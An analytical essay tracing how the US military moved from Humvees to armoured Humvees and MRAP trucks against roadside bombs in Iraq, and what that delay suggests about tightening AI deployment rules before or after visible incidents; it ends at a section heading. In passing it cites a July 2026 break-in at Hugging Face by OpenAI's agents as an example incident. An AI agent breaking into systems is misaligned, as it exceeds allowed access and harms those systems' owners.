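# From Humvee to MRAP: what a wartime vehicle redesign suggests about tightening AI deployment rules before or after visible incidents

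## The vehicles, the bombs and the question about AI

Between 2003 and 2009 the United States military changed the vehicles its troops used in Iraq. It entered the war with the Humvee, a light utility vehicle that came without armour. It then armoured the Humvee, and finally bought some 16,000 heavy trucks called MRAPs (Mine Resistant Ambush Protected). It made these changes because of improvised explosive devices (IEDs), home-made bombs that insurgents usually laid beside or under roads. *Defense Acquisitions* (Sullivan, 2009), testimony to Congress from its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), attributed about 75 per cent of casualties in combat operations in Iraq and Afghanistan to such bombs as of July 2008.

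The danger and the remedy were both known before 2003, but the large order for safer vehicles came only in 2007. People who write rules for artificial intelligence face what looks like a similar choice. They can tighten the rules based on tests and forecasts, or wait until a system has done visible harm. The relevance of the comparison depends on the details, starting with the vehicles.

### Three kinds of vehicle

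The Humvee takes its name from the initials HMMWV, for High Mobility Multi-Purpose Wheeled Vehicle. Production began in 1983, and according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2010) the services had about 120,000 in use by 2007. They carried troops, light cargo, weapons, radios and the wounded. The basic cargo version weighed a little over 5,000 pounds empty and cost roughly $50,000 in 2010 dollars. It had an aluminium body and a flat underside, and it sat low over the road.

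An up-armoured Humvee is a Humvee with added armour, fitted either at the factory (the M1114) or with a kit that mechanics bolt on in the field. Fully loaded, the later versions weighed between 12,100 and 14,800 pounds, and GAO put the base price at $186,000. The armour thickened the sides and the glass, but the underside remained flat.

MRAPs are a family of trucks from several manufacturers, all with armour plate and a V-shaped hull. The Congressional Research Service's *Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP) Vehicles* (2011) gives the earlier models a weight of 14 to 24 tons. The U.S. Army's *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles (MRAP), Army* (2013) gives fully loaded weights of about 34,000 to 60,000 pounds across the family. The Pentagon bought them in three sizes. Category I carried up to seven people in cities, Category II up to eleven for convoy escort, troop transport and similar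 work, and Category III up to thirteen for clearing mines and bombs from roads. A lighter model for the mountains of Afghanistan, the M-ATV, followed in 2009.

The price of an MRAP depends on what the figure includes. GAO lists the M-ATV at $445,000 for the bare vehicle and about $1.4 million with radios, other mission equipment and transport. For the earlier models, Sullivan reports a total of $22.7 billion in procurement funding for just over 16,000 vehicles, which is also about $1.4 million each.

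### What a blast from below does

*Blast Mines*, by Ramasamy, Hill and colleagues, describes what happens when a vehicle sets off a buried charge. The explosive turns almost at once into gas at more than a million pounds per square inch. A shock wave travels up through the soil, and most of it reflects off the surface, cracking the soil above the charge. Gas bursts through the cracks and throws the soil upwards at 800 to 2,000 miles an hour in a hollow cone around the gas. With a typical anti-vehicle mine of 5 to 8 kilograms, the gas expands against the vehicle's underside in the first 5 to 10 milliseconds. The soil hits just after the gas and pushes for another 50 to 100 milliseconds.

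The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008) lists three ways this harms the people inside: fragmentation, blast overpressure and acceleration. Fragments are stones, pieces of the bomb's casing, and metal torn from the vehicle. Armour stops most of the small ones. Blast overpressure is the sudden jump in air pressure, which damages organs that contain air, such as the lungs and the gut. An armoured shell weakens it a great deal. In one experiment that Ramasamy and colleagues cite, 17 kilograms of explosive set off three metres from an armoured vehicle produced a peak pressure 28 times as high outside the vehicle as inside. Overpressure is therefore a serious threat mainly when the hull breaks open, the charge is very close to the hull, or the charge is very large.

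Acceleration is harder to keep out because the armour itself transmits it. The floor bulges upward under the occupants' feet, and *Blast Injury in the Spine* describes how this can drive the legs up, rotate the pelvis and bend the lower back. The whole vehicle also leaps and drops again, and anyone without a seat belt may hit the roof. Thicker doors don't prevent these injuries, which Ramasamy and colleagues consider the most significant in a mine blast under a vehicle, especially now that better armour stops many of the fragments.

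Designers have three main ways to reduce the push from below.

The first is the shape of the hull. Gas from the blast slows down and piles up against a flat floor, giving its momentum to the vehicle, but it keeps moving along the sloping sides of a V and escapes to the left and right. In field experiments, the same amount of explosive threw a V-shaped hull only a third as high as a flat one. Since height is proportional to the square of launch speed, the V-shaped hull must have left the ground at about 58 per cent of the flat hull's speed. If the two weighed the same, the V-shaped hull took up roughly two-fifths less momentum.

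Mass helps because acceleration equals force divided by mass. Under the same force, a 32,500-pound M-ATV would accelerate at less than half the rate of an up-armoured Humvee, even if their hulls had the same shape. Ground clearance helps because the blast weakens with distance. But a taller vehicle is easier to see and ambush, and many village streets are too narrow for a large one.

The fullest combat records from before Iraq come from Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, where insurgents mined the roads throughout the 1970s. *Protection of Light Skinned Vehicles Against Landmines* (Lester, 1996), a review for the Australian defence department, collected the casualty rates. Of 172 people in unprotected Land Rovers that hit mines, 22 per cent died. The share was 8 per cent in Land Rovers with steel deflectors and other retrofits (protection added to a vehicle already in use), and 0.3 per cent, or 2 deaths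 among 578 people, in vehicles with a V-shaped hull on a Land Rover chassis. Retrofits came much closer to the redesign in heavy trucks, where 10 per cent of people died in unprotected trucks, 0.7 per cent in retrofitted ones and 0.3 per cent in those with V-shaped hulls. Bolt-on protection seems to work much better on tall, heavy vehicles than on low, light ones.

These are field records, not controlled trials. The Rhodesian forces also enforced speed limits and seat belts, which probably account for part of the fall in deaths. Most of the mines they hit went off under a wheel, whereas a bomb set off by wire or radio can explode under the middle of the vehicle. Lester argued that armour could cope with a blast under a Humvee's front wheel, because the front wheels stand well ahead of the cabin, but that the vehicle's low belly would probably make a blast under the centreline "much more deadly".

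GAO later scored an up-armoured Humvee and an M-ATV against different weapons, with higher numbers for better protection.

| | Up-armoured Humvee | M-ATV |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded weight (pounds) | 12,100–14,800 | 32,500 |
| Ground clearance (inches) | 13–17 | 13.6 |
| Mine from below | 2 | 3 |
| IED from below | 1 | 3 |
| IED from the side | 4 | 4 |
| Armour-piercing charge from the side | 2 | 3 |
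| Rocket-propelled grenade from the side | 1 | 1 |
| Small arms from the side | 4 | 4 |

The two vehicles differ most in how well they protect against bombs that explode underneath them. They score the same against an ordinary roadside bomb, and from the side the M-ATV does better only against explosively formed penetrators, charges that fire a slug of metal through armour. The M-ATV does not stand higher off the ground, so its advantage from below must come from its hull and weight. The number of lives an MRAP saves therefore depends heavily on where the enemy puts the bomb.

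A V-shaped hull does not guarantee safety either. *Identical fracture patterns in combat vehicle blast injuries*, a case series from the military hospital in Kandahar, describes pairs of American soldiers who rode in the same MRAP, a vehicle of about 20,000 kilograms, and suffered strikingly similar fractures in an explosion. Ramasamy and colleagues state that an insurgent with enough explosive can defeat any vehicle.

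### From the invasion to 16,000 vehicles

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, and that year the Army and Marines used a small number of MRAPs to clear bombs from roads. In January 2004 the Marine Corps approved armour for all its vehicles in Iraq, and by April it had fitted a first set of plates. On 17 February 2005 Marine commanders in Iraq asked for 1,169 MRAPs. In June 2005 the head of the Marine Corps decided to replace every Humvee in Iraq with the factory-armoured M1114, which began to arrive in September. Commanders asked for 185 MRAPs in May 2006 and for 1,000 more in July. The first contract came in November 2006, and deliveries under it began in February 2007. In May 2007 the Secretary of Defense, Robert Gates, made the MRAP the Pentagon's highest purchasing priority. Manufacturers had built 6,935 by March 2008 and 16,204 by July 2009, when 13,848 were with troops in Iraq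 and Afghanistan. The dates up to May 2007 come mostly from the Department of Defense Inspector General, and the production figures come from Sullivan.

### Deployment rules and two separate claims

For AI, the counterpart of the order to buy a safer vehicle is a deployment rule, meaning any binding or self-imposed condition on releasing or running an AI system. Legislatures, regulators and developers all make such rules. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans employers and schools from using AI systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The California Department of Motor Vehicles requires a company to hold a permit before it runs driverless cars on public roads. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, committed in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, to withhold models with certain dangerous capabilities until it had matching safeguards.

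Tightening a rule is reactive when it happens after a visible incident and because of it. A visible incident is a harmful or alarming event that the public and lawmakers learn of and connect to a particular system. It need not injure anyone. One example is the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tightening is anticipatory when it comes before serious harm and is based on tests, forecasts or near misses. The MRAP order of 2007 was reactive. An order in 2002, based on mine tests and other countries' experience, would have been anticipatory for the war in Iraq. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, because a rule that appears a month after an incident may have been in drafting for years.

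People who cite a precedent like the MRAP tend to combine two claims. One is a prediction that AI rules will tighten only after visible harm. If somebody tightened even one important rule because of test results, that prediction would be false. Replacing "only" with "mostly" makes it harder to refute and probably closer to what its supporters believe. Either way, the Humvee is a single case, so it cannot show what institutions usually do.

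The other claim is a judgement about whether tightening rules only after visible harm is too late or acceptable. It requires weighing the harm people suffer during the response lag (the time from the first clear warning or incident to protection that works in the field) against the drawbacks of acting early. Those drawbacks include the money spent, the benefits of systems that people could not use in the meantime, and the chance of guarding against the wrong danger. People can consistently expect rules to trail incidents and think this sensible, because they believe incidents reveal which dangers are real, or think waiting disastrous and expect governments to act in time.

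Comparisons between the campaign against IEDs and AI policy are rare, and the best developed one draws a different lesson. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Nicholas Dockery, a US Army Special Forces officer, focuses not on the MRAP but on the Joint IED Defeat Organization, the Pentagon office in charge of countering the bombs. The office received $18 billion between 2006 and 2011 but neither produced a comprehensive strategic plan nor measured how well the technology it bought worked in that period. Its successor did little better. Between 2012 and 2015, officials decided whether to continue or end eight of 95 projects without an adequate assessment, at a cost of $112.5 million. Dockery fears that the Pentagon will buy AI in the same way, and urges it to examine contracts before signing them, demand cost data and explanations of how the systems work, and collect users'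 opinions.

This is advice to a buyer of AI, and it leaves open when a government should restrict the use of AI systems. But it bears on whether to wait, because a government that acts only once casualties are in the news will act in a hurry, and Dockery's figures illustrate the possible consequences. The MRAP programme was also hurried, yet Sullivan rated its results as very good overall. Its managers accepted only proven technology and kept their requirements to a minimum. They also started with four vehicles from each manufacturer for blast and road tests, although they ordered thousands more before operational testing began.

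## Why a known danger did not lead to an order for safer vehicles

The managers of the MRAP programme could insist on proven technology because the V-shaped hull was about thirty years old when they started. Army engineers had recommended mine-resistant vehicles since 1991, and companies in several countries sold them. But neither the Army nor the Marine Corps had a requirement for such vehicles, apart from a handful for clearing mines. A requirement is the Pentagon's official finding that it needs a piece of equipment, and the services normally cannot fund or buy it without one.

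### What the services knew before 2003

According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, mines caused 23 per cent of American vehicle losses in the Second World War, 56 per cent in Korea, 70 per cent in Vietnam, 59 per cent in Operation Desert Storm in 1991 and 60 per cent in Somalia in the early 1990s. The share probably rose partly because later opponents had fewer other means of destroying a vehicle. The percentages also don't measure how many vehicles mines destroyed, and in Somalia the number was small. Wayne Sinclair, a Marine engineer officer who had lived in South Africa, counted at least eight vehicles and 16 Americans as victims of mines there between December 1992 and March 1994. Franz Gayl, a civilian science adviser at Marine Corps headquarters, quotes Sinclair's article at length in *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicle Case Study* (2008).

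Army engineers twice called for mine-resistant vehicles. In a report after Desert Storm, they recommended that the Army's vehicle command require mine-resistant technology in the design of all future tactical vehicles. In June 1994, they reported on Somalia, where the Army had fitted Humvees with kits that protected against less than 12 pounds of explosive. Anti-tank mines in the country held 12 to 16 pounds, and remote-controlled mines held 30 to 60. The engineers wrote that even with the kit, a Humvee that set off an anti-tank mine was a "death trap". They wanted troops in such conflicts to keep Humvees on secured supply routes and to cross other ground only in mine-resistant vehicles. They also asked for a formal statement of need for a family of trucks, from personnel carriers to fuel tankers, that could withstand 16 to 30 pounds of explosive. Both reports circulated throughout the Army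 and the Marine Corps.

Rhodesia and South Africa had built mine-protected vehicles since the 1970s, and the Inspector General credits such designs with cutting mine injuries by 60 to 70 per cent, in addition to the fall in deaths that Lester recorded. Zimbabwe's soldiers in the UN force in Somalia drove 1970s mine-protected trucks and, according to Sinclair, suffered no casualties from mines. In April 2002 a study for the Army's countermine office examined seven models, including the Casspir, the RG-31, the Cougar and the Buffalo, all of which American troops later used in Iraq. It also recorded that the Army had bought a limited number of mine-protected vehicles for Bosnia and Kosovo but had no formal requirement for more, and that in May 2001 its deputy chief of staff for plans and operations had ended an effort to buy another small batch.

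In February 2003, a month before the invasion of Iraq, the Army issued a guide to mines and explosive hazards there. The Army warned commanders that the Iraqi military had 22 years of experience with mines, booby traps and improvised bombs, and told them to expect remote-controlled roadside bombs and car bombs during both the war and the occupation.

Some of the reasons for not acting on all this were respectable. Marines go to war by ship and aircraft, and MRAPs are large and heavy. In 2002 and 2003, Roy McGriff, a Marine logistics officer who helped coin the name MRAP, argued for the vehicles at the Marine Corps Combat Development Command in Quantico, Virginia, which decides what equipment the Corps needs. Its staff told him that the Humvee's successor had to travel by helicopter and tilt-rotor aircraft, and that this mattered more than how well it survived a blast. McGriff pointed out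 that the Corps did not expect to fly its new heavy trucks either. Officials at the Marine Corps Systems Command, which buys the equipment, asked him where the requirement was. They could not buy the vehicle without one, and the Combat Development Command, which could have written it, did not want the vehicle.

The Army's history with armoured Humvees also discouraged preparation. *MRAPs, Irregular Warfare, and Pentagon Reform* (Lamb, Schmidt and Fitzsimmons, 2009) traces the up-armoured Humvee to the intervention in Somalia. The Army let the programme fade when the troops came home, rushed it forward again for Bosnia and then lost interest a second time. When the United States invaded Iraq, about 2 per cent of the Army's 110,000 Humvees had armour.

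The Inspector General concluded that the Pentagon had had time to develop requirements for mine-resistant vehicles, fund them and buy them before the insurgency began. That is fair about the threat, but the scale of the need was much harder to foresee. Lamb and colleagues concede that before 2003 it was not clear the Pentagon needed a large fleet of MRAPs, but they find the shortage of armoured Humvees and armoured cars much harder to justify. Even the Marine officers who championed the MRAP wanted only a modest stock in the war reserves. That stock would not have protected most of the troops in Iraq, but it would have given the services some vehicles to send at once and, more usefully, manufacturers with experience of building them.

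### The request of 17 February 2005

In June 2003 a military police commander in Iraq asked for armoured security vehicles, which are lighter than MRAPs but have a similar purpose, and by September other commanders there were asking for MRAPs. In December 2003 Marines asked for 27 blast-protected vehicles for engineers and bomb-disposal teams, and received the first in October 2004.

The Marines made their large request through an urgent need statement, a formal request from commanders in combat for equipment they need at once. A working group at the Combat Development Command first had to study the request and propose a course of action to the Marine Requirements Oversight Council, a body of senior generals. The council had to approve the request before another office could find the money, the Combat Development Command could turn the request into a statement of need, and the Systems Command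 could buy the equipment.

Brigadier General Dennis Hejlik, the deputy commander of the Marine force in western Iraq, signed the request on 17 February 2005. He wanted 1,169 MRAPs: 759 for general combat use, 229 for carrying troops, 65 for bomb disposal and engineering, 58 for cargo and 58 as ambulances. Gayl reckons they would have replaced between a quarter and a third of the Humvees in the area. Each vehicle had to protect its crew against at least 30 pounds of explosive under any wheel and 15 pounds anywhere else underneath. The request's advocates expected each vehicle to cost $500,000 to $1 million, so the whole order would have cost roughly $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion.

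The Combat Development Command received the request on 22 February, and two offices at Marine headquarters commented on it in early March. The logistics office, which had the lead, thought an ordinary request was more appropriate than an urgent one. It asked who would drive and maintain the vehicles, what loads they would carry and whether they would replace existing trucks. The office responsible for ground combat, which had only a supporting role, called the need valid but warned that meeting it would cost billions of dollars. It suggested asking the joint task force on IEDs for money and recommended a permanent MRAP programme.

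The working group discussed the cost, the upkeep, the reliability of the few Cougars already in Iraq, and whether such a heavy vehicle suited an expeditionary force. At the end of March it sent an information paper to Lieutenant General James Mattis, head of the Combat Development Command. Its members later gave the Inspector General three versions of it but could not remember which one they had sent to Mattis. The latest version recommended buying a limited number of MRAPs immediately. Mattis told the auditors that he had ordered that work on a solution continue, and that he did not know why the group never proposed a course of action to the council.

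On 29 March McGriff proposed to the Corps' Executive Safety Board that the Marines keep armouring Humvees as a stopgap and make the MRAP the standard vehicle in Iraq. According to the minutes, the assistant commandant, General William Nyland, favoured mine-resistant vehicles. Nyland told Mattis's office to study whether the Corps could develop or buy one to replace the Humvee and to report at the board's next meeting. The Combat Development Command could not show the auditors any evidence that anyone had done the study.

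In May Congress gave the Corps $216.8 million for M1114s, and in June the commandant, General Michael Hagee, decided to replace every Humvee in Iraq with an M1114. The deputy commandant for logistics e-mailed the decision to the other generals, writing that the Corps would need 1,809 M1114s at a cost of about $415 million and that "we are still operating in a HMMWV world". Lieutenant General Wallace Gregson, whose Pacific headquarters had forwarded Hejlik's request, replied to all of them that the Marines needed more than M1114s. He told the auditors that he never learned what became of his advice. Hejlik's headquarters had left Iraq soon after he signed the request, and Gregson left his post in August, so by late summer neither was in a position to follow up on the request.

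Meanwhile, a status paper from Quantico on 10 June described the staff as working on a "future vehicle" with the capability Hejlik wanted, although he had asked for vehicles already on sale. On 8 August the chairman of the working group gave the oversight council a last report on the request. He raised no problems and said that the Systems Command was developing a solution.

The Systems Command, however, was waiting for the council. After seeing a draft of the request in November 2004, it had identified nine potential suppliers by the end of that year and drawn up a plan to begin fielding MRAPs by March 2006. But it could not carry out the plan without an approved requirement, and the council could not approve one until the working group proposed it. The working group never did, and the Systems Command eventually dropped its plan.

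Nobody appears to have rejected the request. Some staff at Quantico believed that Gregson's old headquarters had downgraded it to an ordinary request, but staff at that headquarters had no record of this and did not think they had the authority to do it. The request-tracking database shows no activity on it between 22 March 2005 and 7 November 2006, when an information technology specialist closed the file. A week later the Systems Command awarded the MRAP programme's first contract, in response to later requests from Marine commanders in Iraq.

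### Mismanagement, an unfinished process or a culture

Gayl argues that the staff at Quantico let the request lapse because it threatened their own projects. His best evidence is the slides that the working group discussed in spring 2005. On one slide, the question of what the MRAP would replace was followed by "What does it cut is a better question." Other slides listed more Humvee armour, light armoured vehicles and electronic jammers as alternatives. According to Gayl, none of the slides included casualty figures or covered what would happen if the Marines went without MRAPs. He concludes that officials "grossly mismanaged" the request and that Marines died as a result.

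The slides show that the staff worried about money for other vehicles, but not that the worry was improper, because somebody has to ask what a billion-dollar purchase will displace. Gayl's superiors also barred him from interviewing anyone in the organisations he was accusing, so he had to infer motives from documents. He was not a neutral observer, either. He worked for the ground combat office that had backed the MRAP, he had advised the Marine command in Iraq in 2006, and he recommended putting his own office in charge of wheeled combat vehicles. When his study became public, the Marine Corps dismissed it as a personal opinion at odds with the facts, according to CBS News' *Probe Blames Marines For Faulty Vehicles*.

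The Corps asked the Inspector General to investigate, and the auditors held 68 interviews. They found no evidence of criminal negligence, but they did find that the Combat Development Command had failed to finish its own process. It did not propose a course of action to the council or ask the commanders in Iraq to resubmit the request through a channel that had opened in July 2005 for needs shared by several services. According to the auditors, this happened because the staff took Hagee's decision to buy M1114s as the answer to the problem and stopped working on the alternative. Hagee told the auditors that he had not intended this.

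This is the best documented of the three accounts but also the narrowest, because it explains how the work stopped but not why so few people objected. A lost file is not a sufficient explanation, since the rest of the Pentagon was not eager for MRAPs.

Lamb and colleagues attribute the slow arrival of MRAPs mainly to the process that sets requirements, rather than to the acquisition system, which many people blamed. The acquisition offices, which write contracts and manage production, fielded more than 10,000 MRAPs in about a year and a half once they had an approved requirement and money. Lamb and colleagues trace the delay to military services that prefer to prepare for conventional wars and hope that campaigns against insurgents will be rare and short, and to a decision-making structure that divides problems among specialists. Early in the war, American experts were recommending MRAPs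 for Iraqi forces while the officials in charge of requirements considered the same vehicles a poor fit for American troops. Some of those officials argued that insurgents would respond by building bigger bombs. Lamb and colleagues answer that by this logic nobody would ever use armour, and that bigger bombs take longer to make and bury, which gives troops a better chance of catching the people who lay them.

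The Joint IED Defeat Organization concentrated on finding bombs and the people who made them, so its work did not lead to an order for safer vehicles. It could pay to develop better armour, but only the services could buy and maintain vehicles.

"Culture" can explain almost any decision after the fact, so it helps to test each account against what happened when commanders tried again in 2006. If the only problem was a stalled file at Quantico, a new request through another channel should have solved it. It largely did, since the first contract followed within six months. But in March 2007, with roadside bombs killing more Americans than ever, Army and Marine Corps generals told Congress that large numbers of MRAPs were still an "unfunded requirement", meaning the services had left them out of their budget requests. The Army's representative said the Army had a valid requirement for only 335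 when it prepared its latest request for war funds. A stalled file cannot explain why so many vehicles were still unfunded after the new request had succeeded. The Inspector General seems to be right about how the 2005 request ended, but Lamb and colleagues better explain why its disappearance caused so little alarm and why approval alone did not produce a large order.

### The defence of the M1114

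Marine leaders have maintained that the M1114 was the right choice in 2005. Much of what they say is true.

They point first to production capacity. The M1114 was already in mass production, and Lamb and colleagues report that output rose from 51 a month in August 2003 to 400 a month in September 2004 and later to 550. No company was building MRAPs at close to that rate. In May 2005 the Systems Command ordered 122 Cougars for bomb-disposal teams from Force Protection, a small manufacturer in South Carolina, which took 13 months to deliver them. At that rate, an order for 1,169 would have taken about ten years. Even in 2007, when the whole Pentagon was pushing for MRAPs, four of the nine companies that won contracts in January had failed by July to deliver on time or meet the specifications. CBS News reported that General Robert Magnus, the assistant commandant at the time of the audit, rejected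 Gayl's study partly for these reasons.

The Inspector General accepted that no manufacturer was ready in February 2005 but replied that companies expand when they have orders. The Systems Command did nothing in 2005 or 2006 to build up production, except with Force Protection. The Inspector General's reply is persuasive, though it cannot be proved. An order in 2005 might well have brought the first MRAPs to Iraq in 2006, as the Systems Command had planned, and given manufacturers an earlier start on the problems they met in 2007, though it would not have put a thousand vehicles on the road in 2005.

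The second argument concerns the kind of attack. Before February 2005, most bombs struck vehicles from the side, and GAO scored the up-armoured Humvee (the M1114) as highly as the M-ATV against ordinary bombs from that direction. Gayl cites a survey that the Combat Development Command itself had commissioned, in which several MRAP models resisted a large artillery shell exploding alongside better than the M1114 did. Still, the M1114 would have been a reasonable choice if side attacks had been the only danger.

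It is less clear how far Marine leaders believed this in 2005. On 21 June, two weeks after the logistics chief's e-mail, Nyland appeared before Congress with William Catto, who led the Systems Command. *Marine Corps Vehicle Armoring and Improvised Explosive Device Countermeasures* (Nyland and Catto, 2005) described a growing threat from mines, including mines stacked three deep. The two generals were rushing 400 sets of underbody armour to Iraq for Humvees, and they called the M1114 the best available vehicle for their "evolving vehicle underbody protection requirements". So they chose it partly for protection against blasts from below, where its flat floor made it weakest. The Marines' own armour kit could withstand mines of up to 4 pounds, and Nyland and Catto rated the M1114's underside as somewhat better than that. Hejlik had asked for protection against at least 15 pounds. The generals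 also praised the Cougar for having "dramatically improved" the protection of bomb-disposal teams, and told Congress that the process for urgent requests had worked well, without mentioning that a request for 1,169 similar vehicles was in that process.

Accounts differ on when attacks from below became common. The Inspector General dates the insurgents' main shift to such attacks to the summer of 2006, but also says they were already increasing in August 2005, when work on the request stopped. Lamb and colleagues find that insurgents were using both methods by early 2005. Whichever account is right, the Marines knew of the danger before the M1114s began to arrive in September 2005.

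Hejlik's statements are the hardest evidence for the critics to explain. In July 2007 he wrote that fielding M1114s had been the right decision given the threat in 2005. He told the auditors that he signed the request because he expected insurgents to find a way to defeat the M1114, and that he had wanted MRAPs within two to five years.

The text of the request does not fit this account well. Hejlik gave it the highest priority and described the need as immediate. He wrote that his force "cannot continue to lose" Marines to serious wounds when a commercial vehicle could prevent them. He also wanted to pay for the vehicles from the extra war funding for 2005 and proposed to skip further versions of the armoured Humvee, which makes little sense if the M1114 met the need for the next few years. But he referred to future threats as well as current ones, and he asked for vehicles that could take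 extra armour against weapons that had not yet reached his area. He may have had both purposes in mind and later remembered one better. Still, it would have been odd to use a process reserved for urgent needs to make a request with a five-year horizon, and the Inspector General gave more weight to what Hejlik had written at the time.

Even his later account does not justify the process. The first deliveries under the MRAP programme came in February 2007, exactly two years after he signed and just within the period he says he had in mind. But nobody at Quantico was working towards that schedule, and the Marines met it only because other commanders asked again.

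The two sides in the argument over whether the M1114 was the right choice also had more in common than they appeared to. McGriff wanted to keep armouring Humvees while the MRAPs were on their way. Gregson wanted both vehicles, with MRAPs for the most dangerous areas, and Hejlik's request would have left most of the Humvees in place. The defence includes good reasons for buying M1114s in June 2005, but none for failing to decide whether to order MRAPs as well.

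### An owner, a budget line and a deadline

Other requests for similar vehicles did succeed, which makes it easier to see what this one lacked.

| Request | Vehicles | Who approved it | First money or contract | First vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2003, for engineers and bomb disposal | 27 | Marine oversight council, January 2004 | March 2004 | October 2004 |
| February 2005, for general use | 1,169 | Nobody | None | None |
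| Spring 2005, for bomb disposal in all services | 122 | Joint task force on IEDs, April 2005 | April 2005 | August 2005 |
| May and July 2006, for general use | 1,185 | Joint Requirements Oversight Council, 2006 | November 2006 | February 2007 |

The two small orders cost too little to threaten any other programme. Each also had a body that could approve it and a fund to pay for it, and the joint task force provided both for the 122 Cougars. The requests of 2006 were as large as Hejlik's, but they went to a council that served all the armed forces rather than through the staff at Quantico. Bombs had also killed many more people by then, so the table does not show how much of the difference in outcome came from the new route and how much from the casualties.

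The MRAP case suggests that a warning needs three things to produce an order. First, someone needs both the duty to decide and the power to carry out the decision. The MRAP request had a lead reviewer, a working group, a council and several sympathetic generals, but each could reasonably believe that someone else had to take the next step. Second, the decision needs money from outside the budgets of the people giving advice. Congress had supplied such money for M1114s, whereas every MRAP would have competed for funds with vehicles that Quantico was already developing. Third, there has to be a date after which the lack of a decision counts as a failure. The working group could report three times that work was proceeding because no rule obliged it to finish. Since 2008 the Marine Corps has sent every urgent request to the council for a decision, which at least makes it harder for a request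 to lapse unnoticed.

The M1114 was only a partial remedy, but buying it was sensible because it was better than what most Marines were driving, the factory was running and the funds had arrived. The purchase still did harm by letting people regard the problem as solved. Leaders could show Congress that they were acting, and the staff could treat the decision to buy M1114s as a decision on the MRAP request. Hagee could have prevented this by adding a sentence to his order that told the Combat Development Command to bring the MRAP request to the council by a certain date.

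A warning about an AI system can fade in much the same way. Suppose a developer's testers find that a model on sale gives useful help with a dangerous task, and engineers add a filter that blocks most such requests. The filter may be the best fix available that week, but if nobody has to decide by a fixed date whether it is enough, the company may keep selling the model without anyone having judged it safe.

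## How fielded vehicles were patched and then replaced

The M1114 was the best protected Humvee in Iraq, but many troops there drove less protected vehicles. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Procurement Policy for Armored Vehicles* (2007) sorts armoured vehicles into three levels. Level I vehicles, such as the M1114, come from the factory with armour and ballistic glass. Level II vehicles carry Army-tested kits of plate and glass. Level III vehicles have pieces of steel that mechanics attach in the war zone. Soldiers still waiting for any of these lined their Humvees with scrap metal, plywood and sandbags.

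### Kits, plates and sandbags

In June 2003, three months after the invasion of Iraq, General John Abizaid, who led American forces in the Middle East, called IEDs his "No. 1 threat". The Army could find only about 200 up-armoured Humvees to send. It ordered more, but those would take time, so it also bought armour kits for the Humvees already in Iraq.

Lamb and colleagues report that kit output rose from 35 a month in December 2003 to 600 a month by July 2004, a seventeenfold increase in seven months. Factory output of up-armoured Humvees took thirteen months to grow about eightfold.

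Congress helped speed up the delivery of armour kits. Pentagon officials maintained that production could not go any faster, but Duncan Hunter, a Republican congressman from California, had House Armed Services Committee staff visit manufacturers and suppliers and clear the bottlenecks. The Army received 7,000 kits six months ahead of its timetable. A kit is much simpler than a truck, but the episode still weakens the later argument that industry could not have built MRAPs in quantity, because officials had already underestimated once what manufacturers could do with firm orders and outside pressure. The Army was still short of up-armoured Humvees in September 2004, when it had only 5,330 of the 8,105 it needed.

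One common kit had armour panels for the left, right and rear of the vehicle, and ballistic glass for the windscreen and side windows. The Army paid $23.8 million for 1,527 kits, or about $15,600 each. They stopped small-arms fire and shrapnel, but their floor protection was meant for grenades, whose blast is far weaker than a buried mine's.

In April 2000 the Army signed a contract for 360 up-armoured Humvees. By December 2006 its orders under that contract had reached 18,105 vehicles and 102,698 armour kits, at a cost of about $1.5 billion. Some kits supplemented existing armour, so the number of kits is not a count of vehicles.

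The rush also let through some bad equipment. The Army ordered 5,900 kits for heavy trucks from a company that the Department of Defense Inspector General said lacked adequate production and quality controls. Kits arrived late, with parts missing or unusable. Mechanics took longer to install them, and inspectors had to check them again in the war zone. The auditors concluded that these problems increased the risk to soldiers' lives.

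### A flat floor and an adapting enemy

Armour on the doors and windows helped against bombs beside the road, but protecting the underside was much harder. A flat plate bolted beneath the floor can stop fragments but does not deflect the blast. A deep V-shaped underside would deflect it, but needs more space than the Humvee had under its cabin. Engineers would have had to hang the V close to the road or raise the whole cabin, and either change would have amounted to designing a different truck. Extra mass would also have helped, but such a light vehicle can carry only a limited amount of steel.

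Hunter's rule of thumb was that a vehicle one foot off the ground takes 16 times the blast of a vehicle four feet off the ground. The figure follows from the inverse-square law, since four squared is 16. Height does reduce the blast a vehicle takes, but probably by less than this, because the law describes a blast that spreads evenly in all directions, and soil directs much of a buried charge's blast upwards.

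In the early months of the war, insurgents exploited the Humvee's weakness by throwing charges under moving vehicles, and soon they were setting off roadside bombs by remote control. As up-armoured Humvees became more common, insurgents buried large bombs in the road. They also began to use explosively formed penetrators, at a rate that rose from about one a week in spring 2005 to one every other day that summer. Penetrators never made up more than 5 to 10 per cent of the bombs, yet they caused 40 per cent of IED casualties. Each therefore caused, on average, roughly six to thirteen times the average number of casualties for other bombs.

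GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008) describes the larger bombs and the penetrators as the insurgents' response to the armour on Humvees. *Study of the Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicle Program* (Blakeman, Gibbs and Jeyasingam, 2008) argues that the shift to buried bombs showed that up-armoured Humvees did not protect troops well enough. The armour probably influenced the insurgents' choices, but it can't explain all of them. By early 2005 they were using every major type of bomb against the whole range of American armoured vehicles, and they would presumably have become better at making bombs even if the Humvees had not been armoured.

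The retrofits and other countermeasures, such as electronic jammers, made each attack much less likely to cause casualties. Lamb and colleagues report that more than half of all IEDs caused casualties early in the war, but fewer than one in ten did by autumn 2007. Insurgents therefore needed more than five times as many bombs to cause casualties as often. They more than made up the difference, mainly by laying many more bombs, and the number of Americans they killed went up.

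The retrofits still helped, because without them the same number of bombs would have hurt far more people. But jammers, better tactics and the hunt for bomb-makers also helped reduce the share of bombs that caused casualties, and nobody can say how many bombs the insurgents would have laid if they had needed fewer to do the same harm. The success of each countermeasure was also a poor guide to whether the troops as a whole were getting safer, because deaths rose even as that share steadily fell.

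### What finally moved the decision

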